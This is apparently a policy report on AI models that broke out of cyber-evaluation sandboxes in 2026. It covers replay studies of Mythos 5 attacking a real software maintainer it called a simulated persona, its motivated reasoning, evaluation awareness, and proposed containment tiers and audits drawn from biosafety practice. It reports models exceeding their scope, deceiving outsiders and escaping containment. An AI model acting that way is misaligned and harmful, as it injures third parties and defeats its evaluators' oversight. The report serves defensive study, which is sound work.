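Such a judgement can be correct when staff make it and badly wrong for the next model, even if nobody changes a setting. If a model misuses the connection in one run in 1,000, the chance of at least one incident in 122 runs is about 11%. An evaluator might reasonably accept that risk if the likely misuse is minor. At the 21% rate observed for Mythos 5, an incident is slightly more likely than not within three runs.

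The first of these rates is invented, but models do improve quickly. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months, a judgement made a year ago was about models that could complete tasks only an eighth as long.

The judgement also relied on the models behaving well. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The training was in effect one of the barriers, and nobody had tested whether it would still work during a long and frustrating hacking task.

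Errors in the tasks added to the difficulty. In some runs, the instructions barred the agent from the network it had to attack, so it could not solve the challenge without disobeying them. The institute thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more creative and more rule-breaking methods, which agrees with OpenAI's finding on the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym.

The faulty instructions do not explain everything, since some agents acted out of scope even with correct ones. The faulty ones also accidentally tested obedience, because they forbade the model to attack the network the designers had meant it to go through. Mythos 5 attacked that network in seven of the ten runs with the faulty instructions, according to XenoSpectrum. An instruction to leave real people alone might therefore have helped less than the institute would have hoped.

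### What the replays tested

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was deceiving as simulated "personas". If this had been an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the model. The institute and Anthropic each tested whether it would by replaying the incident without internet access, and published their results on 23 October 2026.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a long task grows too long, software routinely has the model replace it with a summary and continue from there. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute's researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 pieces of information, which suggested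 or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was live. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its commands.

They ran 25 replays at each of nine settings, which ranged from no additions to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the test's scope.

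With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm someone and was out of scope. But it still continued the attack in every replay, including all 25 with the full set of additions. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) The model usually stopped only when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still continued in three of those 25 replays.

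One possible reason is that the model did not connect what it knew with what it was doing. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A direct question makes a model consider the harm, while a fact in a summary affects its actions only if the model connects it to what it is doing. This might also explain why the order not to attack worked better than the 16 facts, since a model can follow an order without first inferring that the attack is wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

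They also think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, as Anthropic had concluded about its own incidents. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was not. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution and so the maintainer must be part of the exercise, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial.

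The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the maintainer was real and an argument for the wrong answer was always more likely to be a bad one. Two other findings are more persuasive. Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without evidence to justify the change. It also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

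Anthropic's result at first seems to contradict the institute's. When Anthropic replayed the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. In replays from the middle or late stages of the attack, however, the model stopped on its own 2% of the time, and just 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic suspects a kind of "momentum" is responsible.

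Timing could explain why the two studies' results differ, because the institute began its replays after the model had chosen its victim and prepared the code. The type of edit could also explain it. Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning so that the model seemed to have thought of the harm itself, while the institute added facts to a summary. Nobody has published an experiment that varies one of these factors while holding the other constant.

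If momentum is the explanation, a warning would have to reach the model before it commits to a plan. Evaluators can't count on that, because they rarely know in advance which plan a model will choose, but cutting the connection works at any stage.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests?

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, the institute's researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and gave the model a chance to attack a software maintainer or someone else outside the challenge. The researchers measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and recorded the main reason given when a model did not.

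| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

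GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be impractical, so its clean record is weak evidence of what it would do if attacking were easier. An evaluator who had tested only that model could have concluded that internet access was safe. That conclusion would have been wrong for OpenAI's next models, which scored 7% and 32%. Opus 4.8's low score may also be misleading, because it used up its text allowance before the end of the test in 153 of 200 attempts and might have gone further with a larger one.

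Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 all scored 1% or less. Anthropic's own replays showed a similar pattern, with newer models beginning the GitHub attack between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum, but the institute's researchers say they cannot tell the reason because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its attempts.

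The institute has good reason to be cautious. Its researchers noticed in replays of Opus 5.5 that the model generally refrained from attacking once it suspected an alignment test. But a model that becomes more careful about harm may also pay more attention to odd features of its surroundings, so both traits could increase together without one causing the other.

An experiment would have to change only what a model believes about being tested. A small and tentative one by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did roughly this with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Fable 5.2, a more recent Anthropic model, from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%, so the effect of recognising a test can differ greatly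 between successive models. The result does not settle the dispute, because neither model was among the eight in the institute's study and cheating on a task is very different from deceiving a stranger. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company publishes how often its latest model recognises tests but little about how much this changes the model's behaviour.

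The 32% figure may overestimate what GPT-6 Astra would do on the real internet. In 89% of its attempts it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could be hurt. The institute's researchers still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, since Mythos 5 had made the same assumption about a maintainer who turned out to be real.

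A low score helps someone decide whether to connect a sandbox to the internet only if the model would behave the same way when it believed the situation was real. The UK AI Security Institute no longer relies on that assumption. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute says the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and it has committed to running such tests offline until it has stronger controls.

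## Sorting evaluations into containment tiers

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with containment they had judged acceptable for weaker models. Biosafety officers try to prevent this mistake by assessing each piece of work before it starts and again whenever it changes. To do the same, cyber evaluators would need to know what makes one test riskier than another and which precautions each level of risk requires.

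### How biosafety officers choose a level

The assessment begins with the organism's risk group, which reflects how seriously the organism harms people, how easily it spreads and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. The risk group often matches the biosafety level (BSL). *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, for example, is in risk group 3, and laboratories usually grow it at BSL-3.

The assessors then look at what staff will do with the organism, since a centrifuge or a blender can throw infectious droplets into the air. During the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratories could run a genetic test on a patient's swab at BSL-2 but needed BSL-3 to grow the virus from it. The assessors also consider quantity. The CDC manual recommends BSL-2 for ordinary work with blood from people who have HIV, and BSL-3 for producing the virus in large volumes or concentrated form. Finally, the assessors consider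 the staff's training, vaccinations and any condition that weakens their immune systems. A biosafety professional, and often a committee, reviews the plan before anyone starts.

The WHO's laboratory manual used to set out four biosafety levels alongside the four risk groups. According to its 2020 edition, this led people to think that an organism's risk group determined the biosafety level. A laboratory that makes this mistake may build an expensive BSL-3 suite for low-risk tests, or let a poorly trained technician do a dangerous procedure because the organism is in a low risk group. The WHO also wanted precautions that poorer countries could afford to maintain, because equipment such as ventilation systems stops protecting people when it breaks down.

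Under the 2020 edition, staff estimate the initial risk from how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. They then add measures to a set of core requirements until the remaining risk is acceptable. The WHO kept grades of containment, with stricter packages of measures for more dangerous work, but changed how laboratories choose between them.

One lesson for AI is to assign containment tiers to evaluations rather than models. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels ranked models, which makes them closer to the risk groups used for pathogens. The same model might answer written questions about hacking with no tools in one test and attack a cyber range with a live internet connection in another, and the second test needs far more containment.

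But case-by-case judgement can also fail. UK AISI's guidelines already recommended tailoring the sandbox to each evaluation, much as the WHO recommends for laboratories, but staff still did not revisit their old judgement about internet access. Fixed tiers are cruder, but they make it harder to keep an old arrangement out of habit, because somebody has to justify any departure from the rule.

### What evaluators and agencies now require

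Since the incidents, several organisations have published requirements or advice for such tests. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a detailed list of requirements. By default, the model runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. Every prompt must state the targets, permitted actions and network limits as instructions, not as claims about the environment. For example, evaluators should tell the model not to access the internet, whereas Anthropic had previously told it that it had no access. A live monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes out of scope. Evaluators must also confirm that each task has a solution.

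The UK institute described its changes on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). After pausing its highest-risk cyber evaluations, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. Staff must now justify internet access each time they want it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped with the work. The institute then resumed most of its testing.

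OpenAI summarised its changes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It has built network controls meant to ensure that a break-in at one workload or supporting service does not by itself open a path to the internet or other internal networks. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation, OpenAI also requires a monitor to read the model's reasoning. For models in the class of Astra, its next and stronger model, the requirement covers all tool use. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

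The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November for senior managers who authorise cyber tests. The agency advises them to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and emergency shutdown procedures that staff have tested.

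None of these organisations is now willing to rely on the model's good behaviour, and all want people to monitor tests and be able to stop them. The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or built-in safeguards. The Mythos 5 replays support that warning, because even a direct order not to attack sometimes failed.

The organisations differ most in what triggers the precautions. Anthropic's list applies whenever a partner runs a cyber evaluation with reduced safeguards, however capable the model is. OpenAI's monitoring rule depends on the model's capability. The Australian guidance covers tests with reduced safeguards and tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks. None of the organisations uses the number of runs as a trigger, although Anthropic cites the fact that evaluators repeat such tests many thousands of times as one reason for having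 special rules.

They also differ in how quickly they expect someone to intervene. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, a classifier blocks suspicious actions before the computer carries them out. OpenAI's 30 minutes is long by comparison, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged roughly 150 actions in that time. A deadline for people to intervene is still a useful backstop, but it can't replace an automatic block.

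Neither Anthropic nor the institute has ruled out internet access altogether. Anthropic will discuss exceptions with a partner that can reliably detect and halt a model that goes out of scope. This condition is hard to meet if applied honestly, because monitors have already missed such behaviour.

### Schemes that come close to containment tiers

No organisation appears to have published a scheme that sorts cyber evaluations by risk and assigns containment to each category, though existing schemes cover part of this.

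The NCSC's interim advice on AI agents, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* covered in August, probably comes closest to a set of containment tiers. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes its four-level scale for network restrictions. At the lowest level an agent has unrestricted access, and at the highest it has no external access and the model runs locally. A similar scale for hardware runs from sharing a machine with other work, without isolation, to dedicated hardware. In an earlier protocol, AISI also classified isolation by the tools a model can use, the protection of the host computer and the model's access to networks.

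METR has built two containment levels, "standard" and "strict", into the software it uses to run evaluations. METR's *Hardening high risk evals* explains how to set the level for each task. At the strict level, users must specifically permit web searches that the model's provider runs on its own servers. This is a sensible precaution because these searches bypass the sandbox's network, so even a model in a sandbox that connects only to the model's interface could search the web if nobody turns them off. But users can also allow connections to every web domain while keeping the strict setting, so the label does not show whether a particular run had internet access.

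These scales grade containment but mostly leave evaluators to decide how much a test needs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) instead rates six kinds of access an outside evaluator might have to a model against seven security risks, such as theft of the model and stolen credentials. It came out in May, two months before the first disclosure, and is mainly concerned with protecting the model from outsiders, whereas in the incidents it was outsiders who needed protection.

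*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for data that could teach an AI model to design dangerous viruses. The levels are named after biosafety levels, but the paper states that the two systems have no other connection. This clarification is sensible because a reader might otherwise assume that level 3 data comes from BSL-3 experiments.

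*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a political proposal that circulated in the United States in November, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on biosafety levels and nuclear facility categories. The levels would cover cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each. Its main criticism is that no common scale exists. Britain is moving more gradually. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK institute says it hopes to develop practices that could later inform formal standards, and that it does not want to mandate requirements.

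### An illustrative set of four tiers

The published requirements are detailed enough to sketch a possible tier scheme for cyber evaluations. The scheme below is an original illustration, and no agency or company has adopted it.

The model's capability determines the tier at which its evaluation starts. A model that fails most basic capture-the-flag exercises starts at Tier 1. One that solves them, or can carry out multi-stage attacks, starts at Tier 2. A model that may have reached its developer's highest category of cyber risk starts at Tier 3.

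The evaluation moves up one tier if evaluators remove safeguards or plan more than 1,000 runs on the same set-up, because both make it more likely that some run will attempt something harmful. It moves up another tier if the plan gives the model any outbound access, or includes a shared service that runs can write to or that has its own outside connection, because a harmful attempt could then reach beyond its own run. No evaluation goes above Tier 4.

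| Tier | Example of an evaluation | Requirements added to those of the tier below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak model, safeguards on, no way out | The sandbox blocks outside traffic by default. The prompt orders the model to stay within a written scope. Evaluators keep full logs. |
| 2 | Capable model, safeguards on, no way out | Before each evaluation, staff confirm that the sandbox is closed and the tasks have solutions. Each run has its own short-lived login. Staff rehearse an emergency shutdown. |
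| 3 | Capable model, safeguards off, no way out | A second network barrier holds if someone misconfigures the first. No run can leave anything for another to read. A live monitor blocks out-of-scope actions and can halt every run on the set-up. A named person must stop the test if nobody can explain an alert. |
| 4 | Capable model, safeguards off, internet access requested | Staff load tools in advance, and a person approves any outside request that is not on a short fixed list. Sandboxes run on dedicated hardware. Staff read the logs between small batches of runs. Someone outside the team approves the plan. |

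Most of the first two tiers comes from Anthropic's list, while the short-lived credentials and the tested shutdown come from the Australian guidance. The second barrier at Tier 3 follows OpenAI's principle that a single break-in should not be enough. Dedicated hardware and human approval of unusual requests come from the NCSC's advice. The outside approval is modeled on the committees that review work with pathogens, and the small batches address the problem of shared faults.

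Evaluators would first sort their original plan, as the WHO's method starts from the initial risk. They could then redesign the test and sort it again. For instance, replacing a package service with a fixed, read-only copy of the packages might lower the evaluation by a tier. This gives evaluators a reason to remove hazards before they spend money on barriers.

The boundaries are open to argument, especially the one at 1,000 runs. The method is also crude because it adds risks that should be multiplied. A model that can't attack anything is harmless even with open internet access and no safeguards, but the rule would still put its evaluation in Tier 3. Laboratories face the same problem when they handle a harmless organism in a room built for dangerous ones, and the usual solution is to let assessors grant a written exception.

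### Where the 2026 evaluations would fall

The models that caused the 2026 incidents could all carry out multi-stage attacks, so Tier 2 is the lowest defensible starting point. The evaluators had also reduced the models' safeguards, which puts all three organisations' tests in Tier 3 or above.

OpenAI's evaluation would have been in Tier 4, because agents could write to its package service, which was connected to the internet. Requiring tools to be loaded in advance would have changed the outcome most, since there would have been no connected service to exploit. Stopping runs from leaving files for one another would have removed the message board, but a single capable agent might still have found the way out. Checking that every task had a solution would have reduced the agents' motive, but it would have been a lot of work, given how many of ExploitGym's tasks may be impossible.

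The UK institute's evaluation also belongs in Tier 4, even though it had only 122 runs, because staff had asked for open internet access. Human approval of unusual requests would probably have stopped the attack on the software project. A fixed list that simply permitted GitHub would have let the attack through, because Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code there. The list would have to allow tool downloads from GitHub but block new accounts, messages and code submissions.

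Anthropic's evaluations would have been in Tier 3, lower than the other two, because the plan included no internet access, but the models reached it anyway. Any such scheme sorts tests by what evaluators believe about them, so an unknown fault can put a test in too low a tier as well as breach its containment. The table therefore requires staff to confirm at Tier 2 that the sandbox is closed, before the stricter precautions begin. That check would probably have exposed the connection that Opus 4.7 used. The second network barrier would have mattered more for Mythos 5, which first reached the internet with credentials it found during its exercise.

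The tiers fit these cases, as we should expect, since most of the requirements come from organisations that were responding to those incidents. A better test would be whether the tiers fit the next serious incident, which may have a different cause. For example, if a model persuaded a staff member to open a connection, the scheme would help only to the extent that the second barrier was outside that person's control.

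### What the number of runs adds

Laboratories treat volume as a risk because a larger culture contains more of the organism. More evaluation runs add risk by giving a rare event more chances to happen. If runs are independent and each has probability *p* of causing an incident, the probability of at least one incident in *N* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Anthropic's original review found six affected runs among 141,006, so *p* is about 0.0043%, or one in 23,500. The probability of at least one affected run is then:

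| Number of runs | Chance of at least one affected run |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

Including the seventh affected run, which Anthropic found in August, would raise the figure for 10,000 runs to 39%. Six events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 35% figure would be about 14% to 60%.

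The runs were almost certainly not independent, because four of the six involved one model attacking the same company through a connection that somebody had left open. A run on a closed set-up had almost no chance of reaching a real company, while a run on an open one had a much higher chance than Anthropic's overall rate of one in 23,500. That rate averages the two situations, so it is a poor estimate of the risk in either.

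Suppose that 1% of set-ups have an open connection by mistake, and that models misuse an open connection in about 0.43% of runs. Multiplying the two gives Anthropic's overall rate. An evaluator who carries out 10,000 runs on a single set-up has a 1% chance of at least one incident, compared with 35% if incidents occurred independently across runs. But if that set-up is open, models will misuse the connection in about 43 runs. Spreading the same runs over 100 separately configured set-ups raises the chance of at least one incident to 29%, but an open set-up will typically lead to one incident or none.

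The expected number of affected runs is about 0.43 in both cases, but the harm comes as occasional single incidents in one and as a rare cluster in the other. A cluster is probably worse, because many agents may attack the same victim and agents that share a service can pass on what they learn. The illustrative tiers therefore count the runs on one set-up rather than an organisation's total.

A shared fault also affects which runs a monitor should stop. If it ends only the run that went out of scope, the other runs on the same set-up still have the open connection. Halting all of them at the first violation might shrink the cluster of 43 to one or two.

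Small batches serve a similar purpose if staff check between them for any successful outside connection, not just for misuse. With the invented rates above, a batch of 100 runs on an open set-up would include a misuse only about a third of the time, so evaluators who checked only for misuse would often approve the next batch with the connection still open. Successful outside connections are likely to be much more common. For some models, no useful batch is small enough to make an incident unlikely. At the rate seen for Mythos 5 at the UK institute, even ten runs would very probably produce one.

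Configuration mistakes seem to be fairly common. When Anthropic scanned transcripts from its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations. None led to a break-in outside the sandbox, which suggests that other barriers held or that the faults gave no access to anything important.

### When nobody yet knows what the model can do

The most serious objection to such tiers is that they are circular. A model's capability determines its starting tier, but evaluators run the test because they don't yet know what the model can do.

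Clinical laboratories also have to choose precautions for samples they haven't yet identified. Biologists usually begin with strict precautions for a newly discovered pathogen and relax them as they learn more. Evaluators could likewise assign a new model to a high tier provisionally and move it down when they have evidence that a lower tier is enough.

OpenAI did something like this with Astra in August. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that preliminary test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out "Critical", the top category in its safety framework. Before it had a firm result, OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements and added isolated test environments, limits on tools and networks, and more monitoring.

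This approach adds computing costs and delays research. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, although the figure varies a lot. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company also paused two weeks of training on models meant for release, and many Astra and cyber research projects were still waiting to meet the new standard. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that staff were reviewing projects one at a time before they could restart. Some of this burden came from repairing the damage of July, so it overstates the burden of provisional caution alone. It also shows how disruptive it is to impose a higher standard on work that has already begun.

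For outside evaluators, time may be scarcer than money. If Irregular divided its usual 48 to 72 hours of testing into ten batches and spent four hours reading logs after each, the reviews would take 40 hours and leave only 8 to 32 for the tests. Developers would have to give evaluators access earlier or accept fewer runs. Otherwise, provisionally placing an evaluation in a high tier would put evaluators under pressure to skip the reviews.

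Moving a model down a tier is also harder than moving it up, because one success is enough to move it up, while moving it down takes many failures under conditions that gave it a fair chance to succeed. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a model that completes a task certainly has the ability to do it, so an evaluation establishes a lower bound on the model's ability. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have used a poor prompt or given it too little time.

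A record of good behaviour is an even weaker basis for moving to a lower tier. To be 95% confident that a model causes incidents in fewer than one run in 23,500, an evaluator would need about 70,000 runs without an incident. Those runs would also have to give the model a realistic opportunity to misbehave. A model in a properly closed sandbox can't attack a real company, so its clean record may reflect only the strength of the sandbox.

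A comparison with a model whose abilities evaluators already know is better evidence. If a new model does no better than an older one across many hard tasks, with the same tools and several attempts at each, the older model's starting tier is a reasonable choice. The result would apply only to similar tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that an ability measured in one setting may not carry over to another, so a model given a new harness or a much larger reasoning budget should return to its provisional tier. Leading models usually improve on their predecessors, so evaluators should expect to move them to a lower tier only rarely. The savings would come mostly from smaller models and from repeat tests of older ones.

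Someone also has to decide when the evidence is good enough, and the team running the tests has a reason to want a lower tier. Anthropic has seen a version of this problem in its training environments. Its automated monitors flagged some of them as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Lowering a tier should require at least a written reason and approval from someone whose deadline does not depend on the decision.

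## Checking that containment works: inspections and audits

A tier scheme would have given Anthropic's evaluations too little containment, because staff believed that the sandboxes had no internet connection. Choosing a tier is of little use unless somebody checks the facts it is based on. Pathogen laboratories test their barriers before they open and at least once a year afterwards, and government inspectors visit to check the barriers and the paperwork. These inspections have caught some serious faults but missed others.

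### How laboratories test their own barriers

A laboratory's inward airflow is most likely to fail when something changes suddenly. If an exhaust fan stops while a supply fan keeps running, the pressure in the room rises and air can flow out into the corridor. During commissioning, engineers therefore test a new laboratory by making its equipment fail on purpose. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Biosafety Level 4 (BSL‑4)/Animal BSL‑4 (ABSL‑4) Laboratory Facility Verification Requirements* (2023) requires staff at BSL-4 laboratories that hold select agents to show that no air escapes past the containment boundary when a fan fails, when the building switches to backup power, and when it switches back. They must do this before the laboratory opens, every 365 days after that, and after any major change or serious fault.

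The Federal Select Agent Program's *BSL-3/ABSL-3 Verification* (2014) sets an easier rule for BSL-3 laboratories. Engineers run the failure tests before the laboratory opens and need to repeat them only after a major change or problem. If the gauge briefly shows slight outward pressure, they can run the test again with a smoke stick, or dry ice in a container of water, at the foot of the closed door and watch which way the smoke or vapour drifts.

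Other checks are yearly at both levels. Specialists certify the safety cabinets and the filters that clean the exhaust air, and staff test the alarms, look for cracks in the walls and confirm that the decontamination equipment works. For waste treatment, the Federal Select Agent Program's *BSL-3/ABSL-3 Facility Verification* (2023) also calls for records showing that every cycle reached the required time and temperature before discharge. These records are a much better safeguard than a yearly test alone, because a treatment plant can fail months after passing.

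The list of major changes includes replacing a fan and reprogramming the ventilation controls. A few lines of code can reverse the airflow in a room even when its walls, ducts and fans are sound. A sandbox consists almost entirely of software settings like these controls, and engineers change them far more often than laboratories reprogram their ventilation.

### Registration, inspection and the power to stop work

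American law adds a government check to these tests, at least for select agents. *Registration and related security risk assessments*, a section of the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires an institution to have a certificate of registration to hold a select agent. The certificate lasts at most three years and covers one location, named agents and named activities. The institution must get approval before changing the location, agents or activities, and approval may depend on an inspection.

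Each institution also appoints a Responsible Official, who must be physically present on site. The regulations in the eCFR require this person to have every registered room inspected once a year and the results recorded. Government inspectors can arrive without notice and copy any relevant records, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Inspections*. In 2017, GAO reported that a visit could take one day for one or two inspectors at a simple laboratory, or a couple of weeks for up to ten inspectors at a complex one. The programme aimed to inspect BSL-4 laboratories every year and others at least once between their three-yearly renewals.

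The government can suspend or revoke an institution's registration if it breaks the rules or endangers public health, and the institution must immediately stop all use of the agents. Programme guidance archived in 2020, *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, reserves suspension for imminent danger. A suspension applies to the whole institution, which may store its agents securely but do nothing else with them.

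In Britain, HSE regulates pathogen laboratories along with other dangerous workplaces. A laboratory must notify HSE before it first uses a dangerous human pathogen, normally at least 20 working days ahead, and it needs a licence to hold the most serious animal pathogens. Inspectors can enter without an appointment, set a deadline for improvements, stop dangerous work immediately and prosecute. When GAO compared the two countries in 2017, HSE visited Britain's equivalent of BSL-4 laboratories at least once a year. It lacked the staff to visit every BSL-3 equivalent, so it chose which to visit based on the pathogen, the work and the likely consequences of an accident.

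HSE runs none of the laboratories it inspects. Its remit covers all hazardous pathogens, while the American programme covers only those on its list, which omits some such as West Nile virus. Both features are sensible, but GAO had no figures to show that British laboratories leak less than American ones.

### What inspectors found at Fort Detrick

In May 2018 a storm flooded part of the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and damaged the old steam plant that sterilised its waste water. Research stopped for months. The institute then switched to chemical treatment, which required new procedures for laboratory staff as well as new equipment.

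In June 2019, CDC inspectors found leaks and mechanical faults in the chemical system, and staff who did not consistently follow the new procedures. The next month the CDC ordered the institute to stop all its work with select agents. The institute said that the leaks had stayed inside the laboratory and that the public had been in no danger. It resumed some work that November and returned to full operation in the spring of 2020.

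This is about as good as inspection gets, because an outside inspector found a failing barrier before a pathogen escaped through it and had the power to halt an important military laboratory for months. At Pirbright, by contrast, the regulator had known about the bad drains for years and let the work continue. It probably helped that the CDC belongs to a different department from the Army and does not depend on the institute's research.

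Still, the inspectors arrived a year after the flood. A visit every year or so cannot catch a fault soon after it appears. The institute was better placed to find this one itself, by testing the new system under working conditions and watching whether staff could follow the new procedures.

### What was wrong with the inspections

In a 2017 report, GAO assessed the select agent programme against five requirements for good oversight: independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, openness and the authority to enforce rules. It found shortcomings in all five.

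The CDC runs the programme jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. Both agencies also own laboratories that the programme regulates. To avoid inspecting themselves, they agreed in 2012 that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC laboratories, and in 2015 that the CDC would lead inspections of all Agriculture Department laboratories. APHIS still led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories after that. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the 2015 change.

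GAO's other main criticism was that inspectors spent much of their time counting vials and comparing them with inventories to deter theft. One laboratory representative complained that inspectors checked whether "Rob" in one record was "Robert" in another. Experts told GAO that counting vials hardly helped, because a thief could take a tiny amount from a vial and grow more. Laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, but they had had several serious accidents. Some experts thought the programme had contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015, which included the anthrax that staff wrongly believed to be dead, by neglecting whether laboratory procedures worked. The programme replied that validating procedures was the laboratories' job.

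APHIS officials said inspections emphasized security because an inspector can easily see whether a door has a lock, but not whether people work safely behind it. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Biosafety* has the same weakness. Inspectors mark yes or no for whether a laboratory has certified its filters and tested its alarms, so a laboratory that did this carelessly can still get a yes.

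Most of the criticisms led to changes, which GAO has tracked. Since December 2017, each agency has led the inspections of the other's laboratories, and the two confirm this before and after every visit. Within the Agriculture Department, however, this procedure covers only laboratories that APHIS owns. One of the three inspections that GAO objected to was at another agency's laboratory, so the new procedure would apparently still allow it. An outside review in 2019 made eight more recommendations on independence.

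By September 2020 the programme was also scheduling inspections by risk, using one score for an institution's size and agents and another for its past violations. GAO counts its recommendation as implemented, although GAO had asked the programme to find out which activities were most dangerous, and the scores rank institutions instead. A laboratory with a good compliance record could still get a low score when it starts a hazardous new procedure.

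The programme now issues inspection reports faster. In 2016 the CDC missed its 30-day target for about 27% of reports, and one took 224 working days. According to APHIS, the CDC has issued at least 95% of its reports on time for eight years in a row. Prompt reports help laboratories fix faults sooner, provided the inspectors found the right faults.

Enforcement is harder to judge. From 2003 to 2016 the Federal Select Agent Program suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of them at a federal laboratory. For 2024 it reported no suspensions or revocations, and one institution entered a voluntary plan to correct its failings. The counts alone don't show whether laboratories have become very good at following the rules or inspectors are reluctant to use their strongest power.

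Findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. In 2016 GAO's *Federal Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* found that federal departments relied mainly on inspections to oversee their own laboratories but did not routinely report the results to senior officials. OpenAI had much the same problem with its message board.

### An audit for a cyber evaluation

Since the 2026 incidents, AI developers and security agencies have published most of the parts of a verification audit. The procedure below puts those parts in order and adds a few ideas from pathogen laboratories.

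1. *List every outbound path.* Staff write down each way in which the model could reach another system, directly or through something else. OpenAI's plan names the less obvious places to look: shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. Its package service was not even the only one that mattered. Some research workloads could also use a web cache, which fetched internet pages under central controls, and in May agents used it to set up a relay of their own on a public website. The list should include any login that the model might find during its exercise, and a named owner for each path.

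2. *Test each path from inside.* Staff try each path from within the sandbox, with the same permissions as the model. Anthropic wants its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. BSL-4 practice suggests going further: switch off one network barrier and see whether the next one holds, then test again while the first is starting up. OpenAI now has two separate layers of network isolation for risky workloads, so it could run such a test.

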